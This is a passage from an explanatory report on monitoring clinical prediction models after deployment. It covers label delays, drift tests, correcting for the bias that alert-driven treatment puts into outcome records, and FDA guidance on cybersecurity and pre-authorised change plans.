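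This is a long wait for a small hospital. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the most informative cases to label, or using a substitute that arrives sooner, such as laboratory results or billing codes. Billing codes helped make Epic's first version look better than it was, so a hospital that uses substitutes should regularly check some of them against a doctor's review.

They also consider three alternatives. A model that keeps learning from new patients adapts quickly, but it needs frequent labels and has no fixed version to audit. Bayesian methods, which calculate the probability that a change has happened, depend on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods, such as the betting monitors described earlier, assume that the order of observations does not matter, which is doubtful when patients arrive in related groups. Their own proposal has a similar weakness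 because it assumes that patients within each period are independent, so both kinds of test could raise too many alarms during an outbreak.

Doctors create a different problem when they act on a model's advice. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents an illness, the records show a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would become seriously ill without the model. It flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and treatment saves 40 of the 80:

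| | True performance | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Serious illnesses | 100 | 60 |
| Share of them flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Share of flagged patients who become ill | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The more lives the alerts save, the worse the model looks. To undo this, the hospital estimates C, the change in the overall illness rate that the model caused. Here the rate fell from 10% to 6%, so C = −4%. The true share of flagged patients who would have become ill is then

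(observed share) − C/(share of patients flagged) = 20% + 4%/20% = 40%.

C is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without the alerts. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from how much the treatment lowers risk and how many more patients receive it. If alerts lead doctors to treat an extra 20% of patients, and treatment lowers their risk by 20 percentage points on average, C is 0.2 × (−20%) = −4%.

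In simulations where the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected figure for the share of illnesses flagged was off by about 40% of the true value, while the corrected figure stayed close to it. The correction needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients could make that estimate wrong. The correction also allows only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit Epic's model, which updates its score every 15 minutes.

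A simpler solution is to hide the alerts for some randomly chosen patients. This would give an accurate comparison, but it becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. Before launch, a hospital can safely hide the alerts by running the model silently. After launch, it can still track the rate of illness among patients the model did not flag. If the model affects care only through its alerts, treatment prompted by the model does not distort that rate.

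The bias can also be in the opposite direction, as it may have been in the four-site sepsis study. A hospital therefore has to work out how an alert could change each label before it trusts a trend in accuracy.

### What the US regulator asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses attacks mainly through its cybersecurity rules. Since March 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to submit a list of software components and a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale. The FDA issued final guidance on these duties in June 2025. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to evade a model. Like Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, these documents set no minimum accuracy under attack.

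The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 lets a maker describe in advance what it will change, how it will test the result and what the risks are. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. *SMART*, a proposed template for documenting clinical AI, quotes the guidance's instruction to document the modifications specified in the plan. Retraining on images from a new scanner could fit into such a plan, but an unforeseen fix would probably need a separate review.

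The requirements for performance in use are less settled. Dolin and colleagues note that FDA guidelines on medical software emphasise prospective, statistically valid monitoring, but in September 2025 the agency was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in practice. Some decision-support software also falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so the hospital may be the only one checking it. The FDA revises its guidance, so newer versions may exist.

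Even a specific monitoring plan can miss many problems. *SMART* gives an example in which staff review the model every quarter and retest it if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or the frequency of the condition changes by more than 10%. A problem that began just after one review could continue for three months, and the AUROC can stay the same when a scanner change shifts every score. A weekly count of inputs and alerts, which needs no labels, would catch some of these faults much sooner.
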